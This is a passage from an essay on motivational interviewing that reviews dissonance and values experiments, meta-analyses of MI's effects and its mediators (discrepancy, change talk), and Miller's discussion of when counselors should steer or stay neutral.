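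Festinger's theory does not easily explain this result, though other dissonance researchers have suggested that the laboratory settings or changes over the decades may account for it. Bem's theory does not easily explain it either, because people who are told to write an essay learn nothing about their own opinions from writing it. A simpler explanation is that people who have to think of arguments for a position may find some of them convincing. They may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

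The result suggests that arguing for a position can shift a person's attitude toward it, even if he disagreed with it beforehand. An hour of change talk in MI might have a similar effect. But the participants wrote essays and reported their attitudes, and nobody asked them to give up a nightly habit.

### Showing students a conflict among their values

Milton Rokeach's work came closer to the technique of developing discrepancy. Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, ran a research program from 1966 on what happens when people become dissatisfied with themselves. He thought his colleagues should be studying values rather than attitudes, because a person has thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and the values determine the attitudes and much of the behavior. Festinger's theory allowed for inconsistency between any two beliefs, but Rokeach held that the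 clash is always between a person's conception of himself and how he thinks he has behaved. Rokeach produced this clash by giving people information about inconsistencies they already had but hadn't noticed, rather than by making them act against their beliefs.

Students first ranked 18 values, and many put "freedom" near the top and "equality" much lower. According to Brown (1972), whose thesis *Attitude Change and Values* tested how general the method was, students then received a message saying that this ranking meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that opponents of civil rights showed the largest difference between the two values. McLellan, in another thesis from the same university, separates the procedure into three kinds of information: the student's own rankings, other students' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation of them. McLellan reports that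 the basic procedure had raised students' rankings of both values.

An MI counselor would be uncomfortable with the interpretation because it announces the contradiction, an approach that only made Martin defensive. Rokeach's students may have accepted it because it was impersonal and because raising "equality" on a list required little of them. They were not defending a habit, so their response doesn't show that counselors can safely point out contradictions to drinkers.

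Grube (1976), in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*, asked whether the method could change anyone's values. He divided students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th into those whose low ranking he judged to conflict with how they saw themselves and those whose ranking he judged to fit. Both groups went through a procedure designed to make equality seem more important. Five weeks later, equality had risen significantly in the first group's rankings but not in the second's. Grube concluded that people change their values only in a direction that protects their self-esteem and agrees with how they see themselves.

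Of all these experiments, Grube's bears most directly on whether a counselor could lead a client to make a change the client has no reason to make. It's a single conference paper about one value, and Grube could not assign self-conceptions at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The paper also reports a significant rise in one group and none in the other, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference between them. Still, the students who changed had ranked equality near the bottom of the list, and the procedure moved it up. Discussing a client's card sort in a certain way may therefore change the ranking itself.

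### Advocating a standard, then remembering one's lapses

In 1991 Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, and colleagues including Jeff Stone devised a procedure called induced hypocrisy, which resembles developing discrepancy even more closely. A person first speaks up for something he already believes in, such as using condoms or recycling, and then recalls times he failed to do it. Because he agrees with what he said, it is easier to resolve the inconsistency by changing his behavior than by changing his mind. A counselor does something similar when she asks Martin what dependability means to him and then how his evenings go.

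Part of the appeal was that ordinary persuasion can backfire. *Using cognitive dissonance to encourage water conservation* (Dickerson, 1992) describes a study that used signs to get people to take shorter showers. Some did, but others sabotaged the signs and took inordinately long showers.

Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, used a variant of the hypocrisy procedure in 2022 to reduce discrimination among French students. Participants read survey results that the researchers had invented, instead of speaking up for equal treatment themselves. Some read that most students at their university treated French people of foreign origin equally, some read that most students disapproved of discrimination, and some read both. They then filled in a questionnaire about times when they had criticized, avoided, stared at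 or been wary of a foreign person. A control group skipped both the survey results and the questionnaire. Finally, everyone said how many half hours, from none to eight, they would spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination group, and played a computer game of catch in which one of the other players appeared to be Black.

Students who had read both survey results offered more time and excluded the Black player less than those who had read only one. The study had 80 students in four groups, so the finding needs repeating. The control group neither read about the norm nor recalled any lapses, so comparing the other groups with it can't show which step matters. The researchers also left out five students who could not recall any lapse, which is reasonable in a test of hypocrisy, but a counselor can't drop clients who see no gap between their values and conduct.

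Evidence for the effect in the wider literature is encouraging, but the cause is unclear. In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 38 studies, nine of them unpublished, and found that the procedure increased people's intentions to change and their follow-through. Too few studies had measured discomfort to show whether it drives the change, as Festinger's theory holds. They also found signs that recalling lapses can be enough without first advocating the standard. If so, people may supply the standard themselves, or remembering a lapse may be motivating on its own.

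Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2024), in *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?*, compared 16 studies whose first step made the standard strongly salient with 19 whose first step did so weakly. In the strong group, hypocrisy had a moderate effect compared with no treatment or with recalling lapses alone. In the weak group, the effect was small or absent. If this holds, a counselor who hurries through the conversation about values to get to the drinking will get little from the technique. The comparison is between studies, however, and those with a strong first step may have been better in other respects.

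Most hypocrisy studies measure what people intend to do, and intentions change more than behavior does. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* pools 47 experiments that changed intentions. An average change of d = 0.66 in intention led to a change of only d = 0.36 in behavior. Martin's behavior is likewise likely to change less than his statement that "weeknights need to change" suggests.

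Researchers also disagree about which standard people feel they have violated. Aronson argued that hypocrisy threatens a person's good opinion of himself. *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, a preprint with five studies and 774 participants, attributes the effect to a perceived departure from what other people do or approve of. The effect was larger among participants who believed more strongly that a norm existed. The French experiment fits this explanation, since its invented surveys gave students information only about their peers. If this explanation is right, a client who seems to be living up to his own values may partly be conforming to a social norm.

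### The values account and the speech account

These theories suggest two different reasons why MI would work. On the values account, the client changes because he sees that his conduct conflicts with something he cares about. Self-regulation, self-determination theory and Rokeach's work mainly fit this account. On the speech account, he changes because he hears himself argue for change, whatever his reasons are. Bem's theory and the technical half of Miller and Rose's fit this one. Dissonance can fit either account, because a drinker's conduct may clash with what he values or with what he has just said. This may be why Miller could use dissonance to explain so much of the method.

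If the values account is right, Martin could go home, think about Joe in silence and still drink less. The importance of the value should matter a great deal, and a reason such as the price of beer should have little effect by itself. If the speech account is right, Martin should change less if he keeps these thoughts to himself than if he says them aloud. The price of beer would be as good a reason as any, as long as he states it himself and often enough. Sustain talk would also do harm just by being spoken, so a counselor should worry about every minute spent discussing what the beers do for Martin.

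The values account and the speech account differ most over a goal that matches none of the client's values. Suppose a teenager is content to smoke cannabis on Saturdays, but a counselor wants him to stop and spends an hour asking what might be good about stopping. The values account predicts that his views won't change, because nothing he cares about conflicts with smoking. The speech account predicts that he will leave a little more in favor of stopping, and that the same counselor could have made him a little more in favor of smoking on Fridays too. If the speech account is right, Miller and Rollnick's assurance that MI can't manufacture a motive would be too strong. Much of the argument over whether MI is manipulative depends on whether it can do so.

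The laboratory evidence is divided. The essay experiment supports the speech account, since people moved toward a position they had opposed. Grube's result supports the values account, since only students whose self-conception gave them a reason to move did so. Both accounts could be right, because one experiment measured attitudes after an essay and the other measured rankings five weeks after a message. Talking might shift an opinion briefly, and the shift might last only if it is tied to a value the person holds. This is a guess, but it fits what self-determination theory predicts about reasons that people never come to see as their own.

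The speech account also has a practical limit, because the counselor has to get the client to say something in favor of the change, and a client who has no reason to change will have little to say. The clients most easily persuaded this way are probably those with weak or mixed feelings, who can say a little for either side. MI counselors see many such clients. If the norm-deviation studies are right, such a client might also be moved by what respectable people think, and experience that influence as his own conscience.

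An ordinary session can't separate the two accounts, because counselors learn what clients value by getting them to talk about it. Martin recognized the conflict between drinking and dependability while he was describing it. A fair test would have some clients see the gap without arguing for change, and others argue for change without any mention of their values.

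## Does it work, and is the felt gap the reason?

A trial might separate the values account from the speech account, which an ordinary session can't do. Researchers can ask clients how large a gap they feel before and after a session, count what they say during it, and see which of the two better predicts less drinking months later. Several teams have tried this. Their results are easier to judge once we know how much change there is to explain, and MI changes behavior less than its popularity suggests.

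### How much difference MI makes

Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical research. Its review *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* (2023) pooled 93 randomized trials of individual, face-to-face MI, with 22,776 participants. Clients had a single session in 30 of the trials, and sessions lasted from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

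The trials measured drinking and drug use in different ways, so the reviewers converted the results to a common unit, the standardized mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The d of the laboratory experiments is the same kind of unit. If clients' weekly drinking has a standard deviation of 10 drinks, an SMD of 0.2 in favor of MI means MI clients average 2 fewer drinks per week than the comparison group. The average MI client does better than about 58 percent of the comparison group, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

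The table gives the SMD for substance use, the 95 percent confidence interval, and the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. Positive numbers favor MI.

| MI compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 (0.07 to 0.89), low | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.28), very low | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), low | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.25), very low |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.02), very low | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17), low | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22), low | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17), low |
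| Assessment and feedback | no data | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23), low | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40), moderate | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.41), moderate |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.29), low | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13), low | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17), low | 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.13), low |

The largest effect, 0.48, comes from only six trials with 471 participants, and its confidence interval ranges from almost nothing to a large effect. At later follow-ups, MI's advantage over no intervention shrinks to 0.12. MI does hardly better than usual treatment, and slightly worse right after treatment. Usual treatment meant telling people their screening results, advising them to stop and giving them educational material. This result is awkward because Miller wanted counselors to give up telling people to stop.

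MI does best against assessment and feedback. Clients in those comparison groups got reading material and could ask questions but had no counseling, so the comparison comes close to measuring what the conversation adds to the information. Oddly, MI's advantage here is larger than its advantage over no intervention. The most likely reason is that the two comparisons draw on different trials, and only three trials with 448 participants compared MI with assessment and feedback over the long term.

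The reviewers judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. They found no clear difference in readiness to change between clients who received MI and those who received no intervention, usual treatment or another active treatment. No trial comparing MI with assessment and feedback had measured readiness. The finding rests on few trials, but it raises some doubt about whether MI works by strengthening motivation, as it is supposed to.

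Defenders of MI can reply that many of these counselors may have done MI poorly or not at all. Cochrane takes this possibility seriously and asks researchers to check and report the quality of the counseling. The request is fair, but it would be too convenient to decide after a disappointing trial that the counselors can't have been doing real MI.

The evidence for other behaviors is no stronger. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, reviewed 104 earlier reviews on subjects ranging from smoking and gambling to dental care and diabetes. They rated the evidence as low or very low quality for 128 of 155 pooled comparisons. In 11, they found moderate-quality evidence of a small benefit that mostly lasted less than six months. Those 11 concerned drinking, substance abuse and physical activity, and for most other uses of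 MI, its effectiveness was still unknown in 2018.

Newer reviews cover narrower groups. Adams, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational interviewing for substance use among adults in low- and middle-income countries*, found improvement in 6 of 11 studies, but some of those studies combined MI with other therapies. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use*, a 2025 review of work with homeless people, reports an average reduction of 0.27 standard deviations across three studies. That average is weak evidence, because the three studies disagree and the review estimates that a new study's result would probably fall somewhere between a huge benefit and serious harm.

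Estimates of MI's effect have tended to shrink with larger and better data. Wray, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Start*, cite earlier meta-analyses in which MI reduced drinking by 0.25 to 0.53 standard deviations compared with no treatment or a placebo. They add that newer meta-analyses, which pool individual participants' records instead of published averages, suggest smaller and shorter-lived effects. A short conversation that reduces drinking slightly may still be worth having, since it costs little. But small effects make the mechanism hard to study because there is little difference between groups to explain.

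### What the felt gap would have to do

If the felt gap is the reason MI works, MI has to widen it more than the comparison treatment does. Clients whose gap widens must later change more than other clients in the same treatment. MI's advantage should also shrink when researchers control statistically for the widening, because the widening produced part of that advantage. A variable that meets all these conditions is called a mediator. Many variables meet one or two of them without explaining why a treatment works.

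Most of this research reports each link as a correlation (r), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Psychologists usually call .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, so at r = .20 they share 4 percent. When one link leads to another, the correlation across both is roughly the product of the two, so two modest links produce a very weak overall correlation.

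In 2009 the American addiction researchers Timothy Apodaca and Richard Longabaugh looked for evidence on such chains in 152 studies of MI for alcohol and drug use. Only 19 had data on even one link. They found the most consistent evidence for clients' change talk, clients' experience of discrepancy, and counselors' confronting or warning clients, the last of which was associated with worse outcomes. Wray and colleagues cite this finding in support of their own work and call discrepancy a key mechanism.

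The conclusion about discrepancy, though, was based on very little evidence. Two trials provided data on the link from MI to discrepancy, with an average correlation of .18, and only a single trial did so for the link from discrepancy to drinking.

### One trial with 73 students

McNally and two colleagues ran that trial, published in 2005. They randomly assigned 73 heavy-drinking college students to either a motivational session or an assessment alone. After the assessment, the second group read magazines unrelated to alcohol. Before and immediately afterward, students in both groups answered one question about the gap between their actual and ideal drinking. They also filled in a questionnaire about unpleasant feelings, with one scale for general discomfort and another for negative feelings about themselves.

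Six weeks later, the students who had the session had reduced their problem drinking more. Their actual-ideal discrepancy and their negative feelings about themselves had both increased right after the session, and both were correlated with later drinking. Averaged over the measures, treatment correlated .21 with discrepancy, and discrepancy correlated .20 with outcome. But discrepancy did not account for the effect of the session when the researchers tested for this.

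The product of .21 and .20 is about .04, and a correlation in a sample of 73 has a standard error of about .12, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real but weak mediation effect. The null result therefore counts against discrepancy as the main reason for the students' improvement, but leaves open whether it was a minor one.

Students' negative feelings about themselves rose, but general discomfort, which Festinger's theory is about, did not. Those negative feelings are close to what worried Markland and colleagues when they called discrepancy a double-edged sword. Six weeks is too short to tell whether students who changed because they felt bad about themselves kept it up.

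The other trial behind the average, by Rohsenow and colleagues, compared MI with relaxation training for 149 cocaine users and found a correlation of .16 between MI and discrepancy. In 1995, however, Saunders and two colleagues compared MI with an educational session for 101 opiate users at a methadone clinic and found no significant difference in how much discrepancy clients felt. Apodaca and Longabaugh mention this trial in a note but left it out of their average because the published report gave too few numbers.

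Elsewhere, the same review treats a result as zero if it was reported only as "not significant." Doing the same here and weighting the trials by size lowers the average from .18 to about .12. MI probably widens the gap a little, but the support for even this link is weaker than the published average suggests.

Only two of the 19 studies Apodaca and Longabaugh reviewed had tested a full chain of mediation. One was McNally's. In the other, clients high in anger did better in MI than in cognitive behavior therapy, apparently because MI counselors directed them less, in the everyday sense of the word. Based on these two studies, the reviewers wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" that anyone had identified a mediator of MI.

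### Later trials of discrepancy

*Computerized Versus Motivational Interviewing Alcohol Interventions* (Murphy, Dennhardt and colleagues, 2010) reports two further trials with student drinkers. In both, some students had a session of BASICS, a widely used college program that combines MI with feedback on the student's drinking.

In one trial, 74 students received either BASICS or an educational CD-ROM. BASICS produced more motivation and more discrepancy, both from students' own ideal level of drinking and from how much other people drank. A month later, the two groups didn't differ on the main measures of drinking. If a wider gap leads to less drinking, the BASICS group should have drunk less. A trial with 74 students could miss a small difference, but the result is hardly encouraging. Increases in motivation did predict less drinking, regardless of program.

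In the other trial, 133 first-year students received an assessment alone, BASICS, or a web-based feedback program. BASICS again widened the gap between actual and ideal more than the web program did, and this time it also reduced drinking compared with assessment alone. The trial was therefore a better test of whether discrepancy explains the effect of BASICS, but change in discrepancy did not predict drinking, and neither did change in motivation.

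Magill, Colby and colleagues (2017) report the most favorable result in *How does brief motivational intervention change heavy drinking and harm*. They recruited 167 heavy drinkers aged 17 to 20 who were not at four-year colleges, and compared a brief MI session with the same amount of meditation and relaxation training. They tested several possible mediators, including motivation, self-efficacy, beliefs about how much other young adults drink, and cognitive dissonance about the participants' own drinking.

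Dissonance mediated the effect of MI on heavy drinking days at three months but not at six weeks, when the mediators were motivation, self-efficacy and intentions to drink less. It did not mediate the effect on the harm that drinking caused at either follow-up. With six processes tested, one positive result out of four for dissonance could well be luck. If the effect is real, people may drink less in the first weeks because they intend to, and continue because heavy drinking has become uncomfortable. Another trial would have to find the same delay before anyone should rely on this explanation.

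The values account is about a conflict with something the client cares about, and the measures in all these trials barely capture that. This weakness favors neither side. McNally's question, for example, was about actual and ideal drinking. Someone who drinks twenty beers a week and would rather drink ten has a gap on this measure, whether his reason is his children or the price of beer. A better measure might ask Martin how well his evenings fit with being dependable. These trials have therefore not tested the values account very directly, and weak results from loosely related questions can't refute it.

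### Trying to create the gap on purpose

Another way to study discrepancy is to isolate the exercises that are supposed to produce it. Neal and Carey came closest to doing this in *Developing discrepancy within self-regulation theory* (2004). They randomly assigned 92 student drinkers to one of three small-group activities. Some students got feedback that compared their drinking with other people's. Some did an exercise on their personal strivings, designed to bring out the difference between who they were and who they wanted to be. The rest did an unrelated activity in which the leaders gave them as much attention.

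Neal and Carey expected each exercise to create its own kind of discrepancy and to strengthen students' intention to drink less. Only the comparison with other people had either effect. The strivings exercise, which is much closer to a card sort and a conversation about values, produced no measurable discrepancy.

This result is poor for values exercises, but not decisive. Students worked in groups, so no counselor asked each of them where drinking fitted in. The card sort also does little until someone asks that question. Because the exercise failed to create a discrepancy, the trial can't show what would have happened if it had. And Neal and Carey measured intentions, which change more easily than drinking does.

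The successful feedback told students that they drank more than their peers, which is a gap between a person and a norm. This fits the studies that attribute induced hypocrisy to a departure from what others do. BASICS sessions include this kind of feedback too, so their results are hard to use as support for the values account. The discrepancy a student feels after a session may come from seeing their percentile on a chart rather than from a conflict with their values.

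### What clients say

There is much more research on the speech account, because sessions are recorded. Trained observers listen to the recordings and count each statement for and against change, along with what the counselor does. Researchers then compare the counts with clients' later behavior. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 such studies with 1,004 clients, and *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 with 3,025 clients. The two analyses overlap, so they are not independent. An advantage of the later one is that nearly all the original researchers supplied their raw correlations, including unpublished ones.

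The amount of change talk clients produced did not, on its own, predict their outcomes. The correlation was .06 in the 2014 analysis and practically zero in the 2018 one, where the confidence interval was −.06 to .06. Clients who produced more sustain talk, however, had worse outcomes, with correlations of .24 in 2014 and .19 in 2018.

In the 2018 analysis, clients whose talk leaned more toward change also reduced their drinking or other risky behavior more (r = .16), though a correlation of this size accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance. Magill and colleagues stress that the effects are small and write that more must be going on in sessions than the theory specifies.

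Counts of change talk may fail to predict behavior partly because talkative clients say more of everything, and partly because the totals mix very different statements. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019), an early attempt to pool such results for addictive behavior, found that some kinds of change talk and sustain talk predicted outcomes better than others. This somewhat supports Amrhein's idea that researchers should not lump them together.

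Miller and Rose expected skillful MI to produce more change talk and less sustain talk, but only the first effect has appeared. In the 2018 analysis, counselors who used more MI skills, such as open questions and reflections, heard more change talk (r = .55) but also more sustain talk (r = .40). Longer sessions contain more of everything, which explains part of both correlations. When Magill and colleagues used proportions instead of counts, a higher share of MI-consistent counselor behavior went with a higher share of client change talk, but the correlation was only .11.

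Multiplying .11 by .16 gives less than .02 for the whole chain, even weaker than the .04 in McNally's trial. The comparison is a little unfair because McNally compared MI with no counseling, while these studies compared better and worse MI by counselors who were nearly all well trained. Even so, the chain at the center of Miller and Rose's theory is very weak when measured this way.

Empathy was closely correlated with clients' drinking among Miller's nine counselors, but across 21 samples in the 2018 analysis, neither the counselor's empathy nor the spirit of MI was significantly related to outcome. Almost all the counselors in those samples scored high on both, which makes a relation hard to detect, so the analysis doesn't show that a counselor with little empathy would do as well. Still, no correlation close to the original has turned up since.

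### Why talk that predicts change may not cause it

Sustain talk can correlate with drinking outcomes even if the session has no effect, because the talk can reflect how motivated the client already is. Suppose Martin had decided in the car, before his session began, to stop drinking on weeknights. He would probably have said less in defense of his beers, and he would have drunk less afterward, even if the conversation had done nothing. A man who is more dependent on alcohol would defend his drinking at length and then go on drinking.

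Clients also influence counselors. A client who is full of reasons to change gives the counselor plenty to reflect, which raises the counselor's score for skill. Some researchers therefore test whether change talk is more likely just after the counselor has used an MI skill. In their 2014 analysis, Magill and colleagues found that the link between skill and change talk was .52 in studies that correlated totals for whole sessions, but .09 in studies that tracked the order of events. The smaller figure was still statistically significant, so counselors do seem to draw out some change talk, but most of the whole-session correlation apparently came from something else.

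Neither following the sequence nor randomly assigning clients to MI helps show that talk changes behavior. Randomization makes the groups comparable, so a difference in discrepancy or change talk between them is probably due to the treatment. Within the MI group, however, clients weren't assigned to different levels of change talk or discrepancy, and those with more of either may have differed from the start. This problem affects McNally's correlation between discrepancy and drinking as much as the correlations with sustain talk.

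There is some evidence that change talk is partly a sign of existing motivation. Moyers and colleagues analyzed 45 recordings from Project MATCH, a large American trial of three treatments for drinking. Change talk predicted outcomes up to 15 months later in all three, including cognitive behavior therapy and a treatment based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. Counselors in those two treatments did not try to evoke change talk the way MI counselors do. Hearing oneself argue for change may help in any therapy, but it seems at least as likely that people who are about to change use change talk whichever treatment they receive.

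A better test would manipulate what clients say and then measure their behavior. Miller's 1993 comparison of confronting and listening did roughly this. Clients of the listening counselors voiced about twice as much change talk, but Apodaca and Longabaugh list the study among the trials in which the MI group did not end up with better substance use outcomes than the comparison group. With 42 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it did change what clients said without producing a clear difference in their drinking.

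### Which account do the data favor?

The evidence from clients slightly favors the speech account, but only because what clients say predicts what they do more consistently than how much discrepancy they report. The relation between sustain talk and poor outcomes has held up across two dozen samples, while discrepancy has predicted drinking in some small trials and not in others. A good predictor need not be a cause, however. The speech account's strongest claim was that stating reasons for change would itself produce change, whatever the reasons were. If that were true, the amount of change talk should matter, and it doesn't seem to.

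Bem's theory could explain why only sustain talk predicts outcomes. On that theory, people learn from their own words only if they think they spoke freely. MI counselors work hard to elicit change talk, and some clients may notice that they are answering leading questions. Sustain talk usually comes unprompted, so a client has more reason to take it as his real opinion. This explanation would also mean that the more strategically a counselor evokes change talk, the less the client will learn from it, which would be a problem for the method. The simpler explanation is that an observer can learn more about a client from unprompted remarks.

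MI counselors can probably widen the gap people feel between their behavior and their values, since this happened in most of the trials that measured it. But a wider gap has seldom accounted for reductions in drinking. Supporters of the values account have fair complaints about the questionnaires used to measure the gap, but they have yet to identify a trial in which a conversation about values changed behavior because of the conflict it revealed.

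One small study hints that both accounts may be partly right, and that neither the gap nor the speech is enough alone. Vader and colleagues gave some students MI with personal feedback on their drinking and others MI without it. In the correlations that Magill and colleagues collected, talk that leaned toward change was strongly associated with less drinking among students who had received feedback (r = .70), but barely so among those who had not (r = .11). Perhaps talking helps only when people have a real discrepancy to talk about. However, each group had just 30 students, and no other study in the analysis found a correlation near .70, so that figure is probably an overestimate. The feedback was also about drinking, not values.

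The evidence against confrontation is stronger than the evidence on either account. Apodaca and Longabaugh found that confronting, warning and similar behavior by counselors was associated with worse outcomes in every study that had tested it, with an average correlation of .43. Difficult clients may provoke such behavior, as with Miller's drinkers, so this figure may also overstate the effect. Either account could explain the link, since a client under attack defends his drinking aloud and stops examining his values. The best-supported advice for developing discrepancy is therefore not to announce the contradiction to the client.

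A trial now under way may show more about the gap itself. Wray and colleagues plan to recruit 120 hazardous drinkers whom the University of Alabama has sent for counseling after an alcohol-related incident. All of them will have two MI sessions with feedback. Half will also walk through a virtual reality apartment that they are about to move out of, and pick out objects that stand for their priorities, such as a briefcase for a career or wedding rings for a partner. When they load the objects into a moving van, they will find that their drinking already takes up part of the space. Over six months, the researchers will measure discrepancy, dissonance, readiness to change and drinking. Wray founded and runs a company that sells virtual reality tools to addiction counselors, and Magill advises it, so independent researchers should repeat the trial if it succeeds.

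Everything else in the sessions stays the same, so this comes closer than Neal and Carey's study to isolating the effect of a values exercise within individual counseling. But Wray and colleagues also designed the van to elicit change talk. If the students who load it drink less, it will be hard to say whether they changed because they saw that their priorities didn't fit or because they then said so to a counselor.

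## When should a counselor stay neutral?

Motivational interviewing probably influences some people a little, so a counselor using it can also influence someone who should be left to decide for themselves. Miller saw this risk from the start. His 1983 paper included the example of a person who wanted help deciding whether to have children, and he thought a counselor could easily favor one answer without noticing.

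Miller came back to the problem in 2010 at a conference in Stockholm, in a symposium on whether MI and neutrality are compatible. He had forgotten he was due to give a paper and wrote it in his hotel room the night before. The published version, *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 2012), is two pages long and reads like a talk, with more examples than argument.

### A manner and a decision

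Equanimity, as Miller uses the word, is a calm manner that avoids strong advocacy and doesn't rely on the counselor's expertise. He regards it as part of the spirit of MI, so a counselor should have it in every session. Equipoise is a counselor's decision not to steer the client toward either side of a particular choice. Martin's counselor had equanimity throughout, but she picked her reflections with his weeknight drinking in mind, so she was never in equipoise about it. Clients can easily mistake the calm manner for neutrality, and so can counselors, who may assume they aren't pushing because they feel relaxed.

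In medical research, equipoise usually means uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. In Miller's sense, a counselor can have an opinion and still be in equipoise if she decides not to influence the client's choice. For example, she may think that a client would make a wonderful father but not try to sway his decision about having children.

Miller says that "equipoise" makes no sense until there is a goal, because a counselor is always in equipoise about something in particular. The decision whether to steer therefore comes up during focusing. A counselor who chooses to steer goes on to evoking and planning, while one who chooses not to needs another way to proceed. A counselor can also steer a client on one matter and stay neutral on another. Suppose a woman who drinks heavily is wondering whether to get pregnant. Her counselor might steer on the drinking and stay neutral on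 the pregnancy, but the two are hard to separate. If the counselor keeps reflecting how much the woman would want a healthy baby, she strengthens a reason to stop drinking and perhaps also a reason to have the baby.

Miller stresses above all that a counselor should decide consciously whether to steer the client. A counselor who has not decided will still respond more warmly to some statements than others, so not deciding does not make her neutral.

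### Six clients and a waitress

Miller considers whether to stay neutral with six clients. He thinks a client's decision about having children is clearly none of his business. He feels "a little more swayed" with an adolescent who is considering whether to use condoms, but doesn't say what he would do. He would steer a man who injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, particularly in an addiction clinic, where Miller's employer would expect it. He is inclined to steer a drunk driver because other people are in danger. He feels even more urgency about a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time. He gives no reason for steering the last client, a sex offender who is contemplating new victims.

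In his earlier talk on psychotherapy, Miller gives other examples of neutral cases, including whether to marry or stay married, change jobs, join the Peace Corps or have a face lift. Miller (2013), in *Confessions of a Recovering Trainer / What about Decisional Balance?*, adds whether to adopt children, take part in a clinical trial or donate a kidney.

Few people would disagree with his verdicts on the soldier or the face lift. But he doesn't state a principle that explains them, and each of the obvious candidates leads to the wrong verdict in some of the cases.

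Harm to others explains why a counselor would steer the drunk driver and the sex offender. It also suggests steering the adolescent toward condoms, since a partner could catch an infection. But Miller stays out of the decision to have a child, even though it affects a partner and the child who is born. Someone who decides against donating a kidney may also affect others, by leaving a relative on dialysis. One could reasonably answer that refusing to donate is failing to help rather than doing harm, and that people have a special claim over their own organs. But this answer depends on a view of what people owe one another, which the counselor and client may disagree about.

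The risk of death explains why a counselor wouldn't stay neutral with the soldier or the man injecting drugs. But it doesn't explain why doctors often try to stay neutral when a cancer patient chooses between treatments, or why Miller would do the same with someone considering a clinical trial. The best choice for the patient may depend on how she weighs a chance of longer life against the side effects, while Russian roulette almost certainly conflicts with the soldier's own values if he has any plans for the future.

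The fact that a choice belongs to the client tells us very little, by itself, about whether the counselor should stay neutral. Miller says that the client makes the final decision in every case, whether or not the counselor steers. Whether a man drinks beer in the evening is about as much his own business as whether he has children, and Miller developed MI for drinkers. If counselors had to stay neutral on every choice that belongs to the client, they could hardly use MI at all.

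A combination of criteria works better. A counselor has good reason to steer when the client may seriously harm someone else, whatever the client values, and also when the client's own values clearly favor one option. She should stay neutral when two well-informed people in the client's position could reasonably choose differently. This rule fits most of Miller's verdicts, but it is unclear how it applies to Martin's four beers, or to a marriage that is unhappy without being dangerous. The counselor also has to decide during focusing whether to steer, often before she knows what the client values, so she may need to start neutrally and decide later.

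Miller likes a quicker check that Moyers suggested, called the waitress test. The counselor imagines a waitress who works on her feet for ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counselor's salary, and asks whether she would accept the counselor having no opinion about what this client should do. She surely wouldn't for the drunk driver. If the client were deciding whether to have children, the waitress would probably be relieved that the counselor stayed neutral.

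The test helps identify counselors who use neutrality to avoid an unpleasant responsibility. It is much less useful for deciding whether steering is acceptable, because taxpayers can want things that a counselor has no right to pursue. For example, the waitress may want counselors to encourage kidney donation because her taxes also pay for dialysis, or to encourage unhappy couples to stay together for the children. The test also relies on the unargued assumption that paying for counseling entitles someone to choose its goal.

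### Rogers was selective too

Rogers is the obvious model for a neutral counselor, but his own sessions suggest that intending to be neutral isn't enough. Truax had five psychotherapists, who did not know what he expected to find, rate exchanges from 20 of Rogers's sessions. According to Miller, Rogers's empathy and acceptance tended to follow certain kinds of client statement and were unrelated to others. Clients also made the statements he responded to warmly more often as the session went on. Miller takes these to be statements in which clients favored change or spoke well of themselves. Rogers denied that he was responding selectively.

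Rogers may not have caused the increase, because clients who are getting better tend to say more hopeful things, and most counselors would respond warmly to them. Truax's study is better evidence that Rogers was selective than that his selectivity changed anyone. But his selectivity should still worry a counselor who is trying to be neutral, since few people cared more than Rogers about not directing clients.

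Miller's concern about uneven reflections assumes that what clients say in a session affects what they later decide, which recordings of sessions support only weakly. An hour in which the counselor reflects one side more than the other is therefore unlikely to lead someone who is content without children to have one. But a client who is almost evenly divided needs only a slight push, and she can't undo having a child, so it makes sense to be careful.

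MI training may make it harder to stay neutral when a client is deciding whether to have a child. A counselor who has spent years listening for change talk may treat having a child as the change, because it would alter the client's life. She will then tend to respond to the reasons for it and pass over the reasons against it, although nobody has decided that the client should have a child.

Miller and Rollnick are "provisionally persuaded" that neutral counseling is not MI, because MI requires a change goal and a counselor who strategically moves toward it. Miller points out, however, that neutral counseling uses the same listening skills and spirit, and that counselors can use research on change talk to avoid tipping the client. It also differs from Rogers's counseling, in which the counselor would neither pursue a goal nor take deliberate steps to avoid one. Miller adds that the label matters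 much less than doing the right thing for the client. That is true, but the label has at least one practical use. A counselor whose hospital asks her to "do MI" with possible kidney donors should realize that, by Miller's definition, the hospital has asked her to steer them.

### Keeping the balance in a conversation about children

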